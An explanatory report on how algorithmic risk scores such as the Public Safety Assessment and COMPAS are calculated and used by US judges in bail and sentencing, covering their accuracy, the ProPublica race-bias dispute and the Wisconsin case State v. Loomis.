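# Algorithmic risk scores in bail and sentencing when the judge formally decides

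## Bail and sentencing decisions, and the scores judges receive

A risk tool is a fixed procedure that uses facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, to estimate future misconduct. It produces a risk score, which is a number or a level such as low, moderate or high. Courts across the United States, and some elsewhere, give these scores to judges at bail hearings, which settle where an accused person waits for trial, and at sentencing hearings, which settle the punishment after a conviction. The law leaves both decisions to the judge, but people disagree about whether judges in practice treat the score as one consideration or simply approve the outcome it indicates.

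### The bail hearing

Soon after an arrest, a judge (in some counties a magistrate or hearing officer) decides whether to release the accused and on what terms. In a study of 251,917 New York City arraignments, the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) found that nearly every decision was one of four: release on recognizance (ROR), which relies on a promise to return; supervised release; money bail; or remand to jail.

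Money bail is meant to ensure that defendants return to court. Most Californians who post it buy a bond from a commercial company for about 10 percent of the bail amount, and they generally do not get that fee back even if prosecutors never file charges, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Services Program Year 4, 2026* (2026). People who cannot pay often stay in jail, so a judge who sets bail may in effect be ordering detention. Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023, and New Jersey runs a mostly cashless system based on risk. *NJ Courts Report Bail Reform Successes, COVID Snags* (Lowrey, 2026) described the New Jersey system as still operating in January 2026.

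The law's two main aims for bail are to prevent flight and to prevent danger. California judges may detain people who threaten public safety or seem unlikely to return to court. New York's statute is narrower and directs judges to choose whatever restriction will "reasonably assure" a return to court, although it also lists factors with no obvious bearing on that. Bail is not meant to punish, because the law presumes the accused innocent. Siegler, in *Freedom Denied*, quotes the Supreme Court's rule for federal cases that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial is the "carefully limited exception". Minnesota's court rules also start from release without conditions, as Johnson (2024) explains in *Bail and Pretrial Release in Minnesota*. Bail suits a risk score better than any other decision in a criminal case because the judge's task is largely to forecast what the accused will do.

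Judges make the forecast quickly. Court staff in 15 counties timed nearly 9,000 hearings of all kinds in June 2023 for the Minnesota State Court Administrator's Office's *Resources and Practices Time Study* (2024). Bail hearings in felony and gross misdemeanor cases averaged seven to nine minutes. The county with the largest population contributed no criminal cases, so hearings in busier courts may well be shorter. For *Some Observations*, Stemen and Griffin observed hearings in four Illinois counties before and after the 2023 reform. Median lengths ranged from four to six minutes before the reform and four to seven after it, but from 10 to 30 minutes where prosecutors asked for detention.

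Smith (2026), in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, recounts a 2017 federal ruling on the notorious misdemeanor system in Harris County, Texas. According to the ruling, up to 45 people went before a hearing officer by video, one after another, for a minute or two each, almost never with a lawyer. Spending ten seconds on each of the seven factors that Texas law now lists would take up more than half of even a two-minute hearing. The ODonnell Monitor (2026) reports that defense lawyers now appear at the county's bail hearings.

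Judges deciding bail usually receive no evidence from either side, according to Pierre Bergeron, a former Ohio appellate judge interviewed for *When Judges Have Little Time and Less Data*, by the campaign group The Bail Project. In California, a pretrial agency sends the judge a report with the risk score and other information, such as the defendant's criminal history or a summary of the officer's grounds for the arrest. Fresno County adds a questionnaire about the defendant's finances, since the state's supreme court requires judges to consider what a defendant can afford. Nineteen California courts send the report to the judge automatically as soon as it is complete, and 29 allow release before the first court appearance, so the judge may see the score before seeing the defendant.

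### The sentencing hearing

At sentencing the judge chooses between jail or prison and some other sanction, and sets the length or terms. Diversion means using another sanction where jail or prison would otherwise be expected. In the Minnesota study, sentencings in felony and gross misdemeanor cases averaged 11 to 14 minutes. A plea bargain can make the hearing a formality. Nolo's *What Happens at Sentencing?*, a legal guide for the public, mentions a seven-year prison term that took six minutes to impose. But the judge can read a presentence report beforehand, so time in court understates the work more at sentencing than at bail. In federal courts a probation officer writes the report after interviewing the defendant. It covers the offense, the person's schooling, work, family and health, and the range under the sentencing guidelines, according to a law firm's guide, Federal Criminal Defense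 Advocates' *Federal Sentencing Hearings*. In Wisconsin the report can also include scores from COMPAS, a proprietary risk and needs tool.

A sentence serves more purposes than a bail order. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, note that sentencing decisions ordinarily take into account just retribution and deterrence. *What Persuades a Federal Judge at Sentencing*, a page for defendants by the consultancy White Collar Advice, adds rehabilitation and the protection of the community. Only protection depends directly on how likely the defendant is to offend again. A 70-year-old man who has killed his wife may be very unlikely to commit another crime, but few people would give him probation for that reason. A habitual shoplifter may be almost certain to steal again and still deserve little punishment. The Wisconsin Supreme Court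 set a similar legal limit in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which lets a judge consider a score but not base the sentence on it.

The aims can also conflict over a single fact, such as a defendant's youth, which tends to raise a risk score but which many judges think lowers blame. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found that Virginia judges in 2003 and 2004 gave young defendants sentences roughly a quarter shorter than those they gave older defendants with the same score. Someone who looks only at risk will count that as an error, even though it is consistent with the view that young people deserve less punishment.

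### How the scores reached the courtroom

Parole boards were the first to use statistical tables. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess built one from the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised, which came out of clinical psychology and criminology in the 1990s, became one of the most widely used tools for probation and sentencing. Probation officers also write presentence reports, so the scores could easily reach judges. Pretrial tools developed separately and earlier. Manhattan had used them for more than 50 years by about 2020, when The Appeal published *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*. Elsewhere they spread mainly with the campaign against money bail, as lawmakers looked for a basis for release other than a defendant's savings.

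Risk scores are now common in US courts. The Appeal's article describes a database with tools from 46 states, the District of Columbia and more than 1,000 counties. All 58 of California's trial courts use a risk tool, and they received 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025. Thirty-seven California counties use or are moving to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor tool with published weights. New Mexico began using the PSA in one county in 2017 and had it in 12 of 13 judicial districts by December 2025, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025). The figures for sentencing are less certain. Stevenson and Doleac list 27 states that use some form of risk assessment in sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it, but 11 of the 27 entries come from a single 2014 article, and the Iowa entry shows only that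 judges may consult a score.

### Three readings of the judge's role

Officially, the judge makes the decision and uses the score as information. Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, describe how this works for the PSA. A pretrial officer calculates the score, looks up the matching recommendation in a table that the jurisdiction has drawn up, and gives it to a judge, who is free to decide otherwise. If this account is right, judges should follow recommendations often but not always. They should depart from them mostly when they know something that the tool leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, and they should mention it in their reasons. A defendant one point above a cut-off, the score at which the risk level or the recommendation changes, should also fare much like a defendant one point below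 it, because one point is very little information.

The judge may instead sign what the tool recommends without independent judgment. Such a judge would be expected to agree with the tool in nearly every case, strange or ordinary, and to give no reasons or just repeat the score. Decisions would flip at the cut-off, and would shift if officials moved it. Courts can behave this way without a risk tool. Harris County had a schedule that set a bail amount for each offense, and judges reviewing misdemeanor cases the next business day changed the amount less than 1 percent of the time. Smith recounts that the federal court concluded these judges were not making individual assessments.

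On a more cynical reading, judges decide first, based on the charge or on instinct, and cite the score to justify the decision when it fits. Agreement between scores and decisions would then be coincidental, and the rate would be the same if nobody had read the report. Judges should cite low scores when explaining release and high scores when explaining detention, and leave out scores that conflict with their decisions. At the cut-off, only the citations should change, not the decisions.

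The agreement rate is the easiest of these signs to collect, but a high rate is the least informative. If the tool recommends release in 80 percent of cases, and a judge who never looks at the recommendation also releases 80 percent of defendants, the two will match 68 percent of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge who reads the same criminal record that went into the score will match it more often than that, even without deferring to it. Low agreement is more informative. Court-watchers for the Coalition to End Money Bond (2026) reported that most detention hearings in Chicago ended in jail even for people whom the court's tool rated low-risk. The coalition is a campaign group, and prosecutors select the cases that get such hearings, but judges who ratified scores would not produce that result.

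Judges often give no reasons for their decisions, and the reasons they do give are hard to interpret. Before the reform in Illinois, judges in the four counties announced between 49 and 88 percent of bond decisions without giving a reason. The Cook County judges who gave reasons most often mentioned the risk score and whether the defendant was on parole or probation, which fits all three readings. Asking judges does not help much either, because they do not describe their own reasoning reliably. In a survey that Bechtel and colleagues cite, 80 percent of judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informs their decisions, and 33 percent called the loss of their discretion a weakness of the tool. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to a 1975 study of bail in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

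Comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off gives better evidence, because they are nearly alike and a sudden change in outcomes has few other explanations. Stevenson and Doleac ran this test on 9,404 Virginia defendants. Sentences were about 1.75 months longer just above the low-risk cut-off, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. So the score had some effect, contrary to the view that it only provides cover for judges' own decisions, though judges who simply ratified the score would presumably have produced a much bigger jump. All such tests need to be read with caution, because a judge who sees only the word "low" or "moderate", and not the points behind it, will treat nearly identical defendants differently even when using the score sensibly as information.

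### Three questions about performance

Whether judges' decisions are any good is a separate issue from whether judges really decide, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi split it into three questions that people often treat as one. In their notation, a tool predicts from recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history, so its prediction is f(X). A judge also sees X, along with things nobody recorded, U (remorse, a gang tattoo), and is influenced by noise, ε (demeanor, the judge's own fatigue). The judge's prediction is therefore g(X, U, ε).

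To test how well the tool predicts, researchers compare f(X) with what defendants go on to do. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends or misses court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does neither. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, clearly better than chance but far from perfect.

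It is hard to tell whether risk scores predict better than judges do, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge's decision is also not the same as a prediction, especially at sentencing, where a long term may reflect what the defendant deserves rather than fear of another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the results of such comparisons mixed.

Finding out whether judges decide better with a risk score requires comparing decisions made with the score against decisions made without it. The tool's accuracy and the rate at which judges agree with it are not enough to show this. Suppose that, for 100 defendants, the tool forecasts 70 correctly and the judge, unaided, 65. Both are right about the same 55 and wrong about the same 20. They disagree about the other 25, where the tool is right 15 times and the judge 10. A judge who defers to the tool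 in only those 15 cases is right about 80 defendants, while one who defers in only the other 10 is right about 55. Their agreement rates with the tool would be 90 and 85 percent, which an observer could hardly tell apart. A judge who followed every recommendation would exercise no discretion but would be right about 70 defendants, five more than unaided.

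## How a score is calculated and turned into a recommendation

To produce a recommendation for the judge, someone gathers facts about the defendant, converts them into points, and looks up the action that the court's policy assigns to the total. Stevenson and Doleac describe almost all risk tools as weighted checklists, in which each fact is worth a fixed number of points and the score is the sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one tool in use that relies on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

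### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts from the current arrest and the defendant's record, so no interview is needed. It makes three separate predictions: whether the defendant will fail to appear in court, whether police will arrest the defendant again, and whether they will do so for a violent offense. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court issues a warrant or responds in a similar way. New arrests include those where the police only issue a citation. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps courts adopt the tool and sets rules for its use.

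| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge was pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
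| Missed court dates, past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date, longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The tool then converts the point totals into the results the judge sees. The total for failure to appear (0 to 7) and the total for a new arrest (0 to 13) each become a score from 1 to 6. For violence, the judge sees only a flag, which appears at four points or more.

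Daniel, an invented defendant, is 22, and police have arrested him for shoplifting while an earlier charge is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction, no court has ever sent him to jail, and he missed one hearing last year. On the failure-to-appear scale, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed hearing. These four points convert to a score of 4. On the new-arrest scale, he gets two points for his age, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed hearing. These seven points convert to a score of 5. On the violence scale, he gets one point for the pending charge and one for the conviction, which is too few for a flag.

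Three of Daniel's seven points on the new-arrest scale come from a pending charge that nobody has proved. A prior felony conviction and a prior violent conviction together would have added only two. If prosecutors had dropped the pending charge the week before his arrest, his score would be 3, and if police had arrested him just after his 23rd birthday, it would be 4. His current charge makes no difference unless it is violent. A 40-year-old with a clean record who is charged with murder would get the lowest possible score on both scales and no violence flag, because the current charge adds only two of the four points required for the flag. Any sensible judge will look beyond the PSA in such a case.

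The points come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other facts stay the same. This multiplier is called an odds ratio. Christopher Lowenkamp, a researcher quoted in a Stanford Law School (2019) fact sheet on the tool, explained that the developers based the weights on the odds ratios and rounded them to make scoring easier and help the tool work in more places. Logistic regression adds the logarithms of odds ratios, so a sum of rounded odds ratios only approximates what the regression would predict.

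Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from adding up the points by hand, to avoid human error, although the Utah State Courts' web page *Public Safety Assessment* lists a guide to calculating the scores by hand. Every report must also show the nine answers and the three scores, so a defense lawyer with the published table can check the addition in a minute or two.

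Software does not help if the answers entered are wrong or inconsistent. Arizona Courts' *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) tells jurisdictions to define each factor as the original researchers did, but their definition of "violent" does not match every state's criminal code exactly. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial systems, and reports a complaint from a manager in a rural county whose state agency had told each jurisdiction to fill in the software's fields however made most sense locally. The same record could then produce different scores in neighboring counties.

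### COMPAS

COMPAS collects far more, with 136 input variables according to Stevenson and Doleac. Some come from criminal records, and others from a questionnaire or interview that asks the defendant about topics such as family, schooling, friends, work, drug use and attitudes. Many of the answers are used in separate scales for needs, such as drug treatment, rather than in the risk score.

The software calculates the risk score by ranking the person's raw total against the totals of a comparison group, from 1 for the lowest tenth to 10 for the highest. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk and scores of 8 to 10 as high. An 8 means that the person's total is higher than about 70 percent of the comparison group's, not that the person has an 80 percent chance of committing a new crime. The same answers could produce a 6 with a different comparison group.

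Equivant (formerly Northpointe), the company behind COMPAS, publishes only limited documentation and keeps the weights secret, so critics call the tool a black box. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct the formula from the tool's outputs, such as one by Dressel and Farid in 2018, which indicate that it is close to linear, much like the PSA's. Stevenson and Doleac note that researchers have matched the accuracy of COMPAS with formulas that use just two facts about a defendant. This is limited evidence of how COMPAS works, because two formulas can be equally accurate while ranking many individuals differently.

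COMPAS can be a simple formula of a familiar kind and still be a black box to the person it scores. A defendant who knows that it adds up weighted answers still can't tell how much a particular answer counted, or whether correcting a mistake in the form would have changed the result. For the PSA, Daniel's lawyer can work out both by hand.

### Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders

Virginia built its sentencing tool to help divert 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, and it set the diversion goal to free up prison beds. It gave a new agency, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, the job of identifying the nonviolent offenders who posed the least risk.

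Stevenson and Doleac report that the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders who had left jail or prison or had avoided it, looking for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years. The version that went statewide in July 2002 gave points for the type of offense, additional offenses, gender, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, prior felonies and prior incarceration as an adult. The Commission then set the cut-off so that the lowest-risk quarter of offenders would fall below it. One early worksheet, shown in the Commission's slides, recommended "alternative punishment" at 35 points or less and advised against it at 36 or more.

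To be eligible, an offender must be convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offense, and the sentencing guidelines must already recommend jail or prison. A violent felony on the record, the sale of an ounce or more of cocaine, or a mandatory minimum term makes an offender ineligible. If the guidelines recommend more than 12 months in prison, a shorter jail term counts as diversion. If they recommend jail, diversion means probation or another sanction outside jail.

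A probation officer or a prosecutor fills in the worksheets, so the person adding up the points may work for one side in the case. The judge gets a cover page with the recommended sentence range and, beneath it, a checkbox for alternative punishment. The actual score is on the pages behind, and the form doesn't include a probability of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac found the jump in sentences at the threshold between an unchecked and a checked box.

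The Commission has since changed the tool several times. It raised the cut-off by three points in July 2004 and removed the socioeconomic factors in 2013. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), a recidivism study found that two separate tools, one for drug offenders and one for larceny and fraud, would predict better than one. The September 2025 agenda of the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2025) included another proposed tool for fraud and larceny.

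In the year to June 2025, the tools recommended an alternative for 49 percent of the 4,225 eligible offenders with a form on file, almost twice the legislature's original target of 25 percent. The form, the cut-off and the mix of cases have all changed since the legislature set that target, so the higher share does not necessarily mean that offenders have become safer.

### From prediction to recommendation

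A risk score alone does not determine the recommendation. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) comes without recommendations, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* tells each locality to write its own table, called a Release Conditions Matrix, before it starts using the tool. Utah's courts list separate tables for different counties. Virginia's bail courts use another tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, whose table combines the risk level with the type of charge, so two people with the same score can get different recommendations.

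A hypothetical example shows how much this step matters. Suppose that 1,000 defendants are scored from 1 to 6 on their risk of a new arrest, and that police would rearrest 174 of them if the court released everyone. A lenient court recommends detention only for a score of 6, while a strict one recommends it for any score of 4 or higher.

| Score | Defendants | Would be arrested again | Would not | Lenient court | Strict court |
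|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 20 | 230 | release | release |
| 2 | 250 | 30 | 220 | release | release |
| 3 | 200 | 36 | 164 | release | release |
| 4 | 150 | 36 | 114 | release | detain |
| 5 | 100 | 32 | 68 | release | detain |
| 6 | 50 | 20 | 30 | detain | detain |

If judges follow every recommendation, the lenient court jails 50 people and prevents 20 arrests, while the strict court jails 300 and prevents 88. The strict policy therefore prevents 68 more arrests than the lenient one, but it also jails 182 more people who would not have been arrested. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone unnecessarily and on how serious the prevented crimes are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of a threshold normative, not empirical.

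Daniel, who scored 5, is released in the lenient court and jailed in the strict one, even though both courts predict that about a third of people with his score will be arrested again. If a judge in the strict court detains him because the report recommends it, the judge is deferring at least as much to the local officials who set the cutoff as to the statisticians who designed the score.

Virginia's increase of its cut-off from 35 to 38 in 2004 had the same effect on a smaller scale. An offender who scored 37 became a candidate for diversion without being any less likely to commit another felony. The state also runs a tool for sex offenders. A low score on it does not reduce the recommended sentence, but a score of 28 or more raises the top of the recommended range by 50 percent, 34 or more by 100 percent, and 44 or more by 300 percent. A statistician could just as easily have produced scores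 for a policy of shortening the sentences of low-risk sex offenders.

### Officers who change the result before the judge sees it

In Kentucky, state-run call centers calculate the PSA scores, which leaves local staff little room to influence them. Local staff in Virginia have much more room because 35 local agencies administer the state's pretrial tool, which requires an interview in jail and includes employment and a history of drug abuse among its factors.

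Riley found that pretrial officers suspected some jail guards of falsely reporting that defendants had declined to be interviewed, just to avoid fetching them. A defendant who isn't interviewed has no score, and a public defender told Riley that a note about lack of cooperation "is used against the client".

When the interview does happen, the officers have to interpret the answers. One said that 20 hours of work a week counts as employment, whether or not the person pays taxes on it, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state's manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse but does not define how far back "the past" goes. When a defendant was close to a cutoff, one officer described trying different answers on these two factors to see whether the recommendation would change. In a few cases it did, and the officer sometimes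 chose the answer that favored the defendant, which a judge could not have known from the report.

Officers can also override the recommendation openly by entering their own and explaining it in a short paragraph. Some do so because their definition of danger differs from the tool's. One was reluctant to let a homeless daily heroin user go for fear that the person would end up back in jail or dead, although the tool predicts only missed hearings and arrests. Others overrode it to protect themselves. An officer who refused to recommend bond in rape cases preferred to override the computer and "let the judge override me", so that nobody could blame the agency for a later crime. After prosecutors made officers at another agency feel personally responsible for the recommendations, that agency printed a disclaimer on its reports saying that the recommendations were automatic and did not reflect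 the staff's opinions.

State guidelines tell officers to override no more than 15 percent of recommendations. Officers can get around this limit by leaving the official recommendation unchanged and adding comments about aggravating or mitigating circumstances. Staff can also add their own views in places without a formal override. In one, the head of pretrial services arranged for her supervisors' written narratives to go into the file. Although Kentucky uses call centers, its officers still write investigative reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, which can steer a judge toward release or detention.

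Interviews can show that these things happen but not how often, and some officers told Riley that they never override the tool because they trust it. Still, overrides complicate any count of how often judges depart from recommendations. Suppose the tool recommends release, the officer recommends detention, and the judge orders detention. Comparing the order with the tool's recommendation would count this as a departure by the judge, even though the judge may only have signed what the officer suggested.

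### How accurate the scores are

The scores of the 1,000 imaginary defendants have an AUC of 0.67, which is typical of real pretrial tools. If we randomly pick one of the 174 people who would be arrested and one of the 826 who would not, the first has the higher score about two times in three, counting ties as half. But even among the 50 people with the top score, 30 would not be arrested, which better shows what such an AUC means for a judge deciding one defendant's case.

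Results for sentencing tools vary more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize a systematic review of nine such tools, which found AUCs from 0.42 (worse than chance) to 0.82. AUCs in studies with more than 500 people ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, so both extremes came from smaller samples. An older analysis of 68 studies reported averages of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

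Researchers prefer the AUC to the percentage of correct predictions because most defendants do not fail. In Virginia, 13.9 percent of the defendants released in the 2023 cohort were charged with failure to appear. A tool that predicted that everyone would return would have been right 86 percent of the time without identifying anyone who would not. But the AUC measures only how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. A judge also needs to know how many people with a given score fail. Very few validation studies report calibration, which is how closely a tool's stated probabilities match actual outcomes.

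More complex models may not predict much better. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2017 study by Jung and colleagues in which a rule based on just age and past missed hearings predicted failure to appear nearly as well as machine learning models that used 64 facts. When Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better tool from Virginia's sentencing data, it explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. The tool could still sort many defendants into higher- and lower-risk groups, but the data lacked most of what separates those who reoffend from those who do not.

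The available data are also incomplete. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission calculates PSA scores for research, although the state's pretrial agencies use a different tool, and finds that missed hearings and new arrests become more common as scores rise. But about 30 percent of defendants in its 2022 cohort had a criminal history in other states, and the Commission could not get those records in time for the 2023 cohort, so some people who looked like first offenders presumably were not. Outcomes are also known only for people whom judges released, and judges release fewer high-scoring defendants. If judges release the high-scoring defendants who seem safest, the results will understate the risk among high-scoring defendants as a whole.

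### ProPublica and the dispute over race

In *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Its reporters obtained scores for over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, during 2013 and 2014, and checked who was charged again within two years. The article opens by comparing two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with a few juvenile misdemeanors, scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting. Two years later, Prater was in prison for another theft, and Borden had no new charges.

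Two people are weak evidence about a tool based on averages, but the statistics showed the same pattern. COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants roughly equally often, but it made different mistakes. Among people with no new charges, 44.9 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, the tool had rated 47.7 percent of white defendants low-risk, compared with 28 percent of black defendants. Differences in criminal history, age and gender did not fully explain the gap in scores.

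Northpointe rejected the analysis, arguing mainly that a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants went on to reoffend. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and by that standard the results for the two groups were nearly the same.

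Both sets of figures are correct, and they come from the same data. This is possible because the groups had different base rates, meaning the share of people who reoffend. In Broward County, the rate was about 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

A hypothetical tool labels some people high-risk in two groups of 100. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the tool labels 60 percent of those who will reoffend as high-risk, and 60 percent of its high-risk labels are correct. It therefore labels 50 people in group A, 30 correctly and 20 wrongly, and 20 people in group B, 12 correctly and 8 wrongly. Of the people who will not reoffend, it wrongly labels 20 of 50 in group A (40 percent) and 8 of 80 in group B (10 percent). Those in group A are four times as likely to be wrongly labeled, even though nobody has treated the groups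 differently.

The general formula is short. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of high-risk labels that prove right, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR the share of harmless people whom it labels high-risk. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the base rate p differs between two groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the tool makes no false alarms. Northpointe tested for equal PPV, while ProPublica wanted equal error rates (FPR and FNR). No imperfect tool can satisfy both when base rates differ, regardless of its designers' intentions, how much data they have, or whether the formula is public.

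A court could equalize false alarms by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants. But "high" would then mean a different risk depending on race, and the court would be treating people differently because of their race, which most critics want to prevent. Leaving race out of the formula, as the tools do, does not remove the disparity, because nearly every tool gives points for youth, and black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones.

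A better objection to Northpointe's defense is that the base rates count charges and arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing. Equal PPVs would then hide a bias, because a black defendant with a high score would be as likely as a white one to face a new charge but less likely to have committed a new crime. The Broward figures cannot show how large that effect is because they do not include crimes that never led to an arrest.

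## State v. Loomis and the rule that a score may not decide

Seven weeks after ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that judges may consider the tool's scores at sentencing, as long as a score does not decide the sentence. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote the opinion, and no justice dissented. The main difficulty in applying the rule is telling whether a score decided the sentence.

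### The charges and the sentence

In February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. When police later tried to stop the car, Eric Loomis was driving and the alleged gunman, Michael Vang, was with him. Prosecutors said Loomis had also driven during the shooting, and charged him with five offenses, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he had joined Vang only afterwards.

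Under a plea deal, Loomis pleaded guilty to the two less serious charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", a Wisconsin practice that lets the judge consider dismissed charges at sentencing. Judge Scott Horne believed the prosecution's account and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor. No jury had considered the shooting, and Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), points out in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* that DNA tests on the gun had excluded Loomis.

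The presentence report included a COMPAS bar chart showing a high risk of pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report also included a warning from the state's corrections department that scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told Horne that the high scores were factors in choosing the right sentence.

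At the hearing in August 2013, Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He said he was "ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime" and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. Horne imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, out of a possible total of seventeen and a half years. Some press accounts give eight and a half years in prison, which, according to ProPublica, includes two and a half years for a parole violation.

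Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In January 2015 his lawyer called David Thompson, a forensic psychologist and the only expert to testify about COMPAS. Thompson said that its developers had meant it to help corrections departments allocate treatment and supervision, and that judges who used it to choose between prison and probation ran a "tremendous risk of over estimating an individual's risk". He also said that a judge could not tell whether the software was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. He argued by analogy that if 95 percent of defendants who go to trial were found guilty, no court would skip the next defendant's trial for that reason. He accepted that judges could use COMPAS to identify treatment needs.

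Horne denied the motion. The court of appeals sent the case straight to the state supreme court because COMPAS was so widely used that it wanted a prompt answer, according to On Point, the Wisconsin public defender's blog.

### Three objections under due process

Loomis argued that defendants have a right to accurate information at sentencing, and that he could not check a score whose formula was a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court found a death sentence unconstitutional because the judge had used parts of a presentence report that the defense never saw. Bradley replied that Loomis and Horne had the same copy of the score. Loomis's report also listed 21 questions about his record with their answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. The state's *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel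 and Remington, 2016) also argued that researchers can test how well a tool predicts without knowing its formula.

That is a good answer to doubts about the tool's average accuracy, but it does not help a defendant who thinks his own score is wrong. The litigation also showed how little anyone in the courtroom knew about the tool. Thompson, the only expert in the case, testified that the risk bars reflect only current age, age at first offense and criminal history. Schimel and Remington, for the state, called this incorrect and listed other factors, including drug use, criminal associates, housing and employment. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, recalled that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the subject, but the court refused it without explanation,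 even though, Abrahamson wrote, it "needed all the help it could get."

The court also did not find that the scores were accurate. Wisconsin had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population, and studies from elsewhere conflicted. A 2007 report for California's corrections department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found that the scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. Bradley wrote that the court was in no position to evaluate this research. The court passed the doubts on to trial judges as written warnings, although trial judges are hardly better placed to resolve them.

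Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence and that COMPAS compares a defendant with a group. The corrections department's guidance describes a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision. That person will get a medium or high score for violence without ever having been violent. Bradley agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a constitutional problem, but thought that considering the score alongside other evidence gives the judge a fuller picture of the person. The department expects its staff to disagree with about 10 percent of scores, and she expected judges to use the same kind of discretion.

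Here Loomis's argument is weaker than it sounds. A judge who thinks a man with 12 arrests will probably be arrested again is also generalizing from other people with long records. Unlike the score, a judge can consider facts that the questionnaire leaves out, but this protects a defendant only if the judge does consider them.

The last objection concerned gender, which Wisconsin judges may not hold against a defendant. Loomis said that COMPAS counts being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it scores everyone in the same way and then ranks men against men and women against women. A judge would need to know which is true, because women reoffend less often overall. If the state was right, a woman with a score of 8 would usually be less likely to reoffend than a man with the same score.

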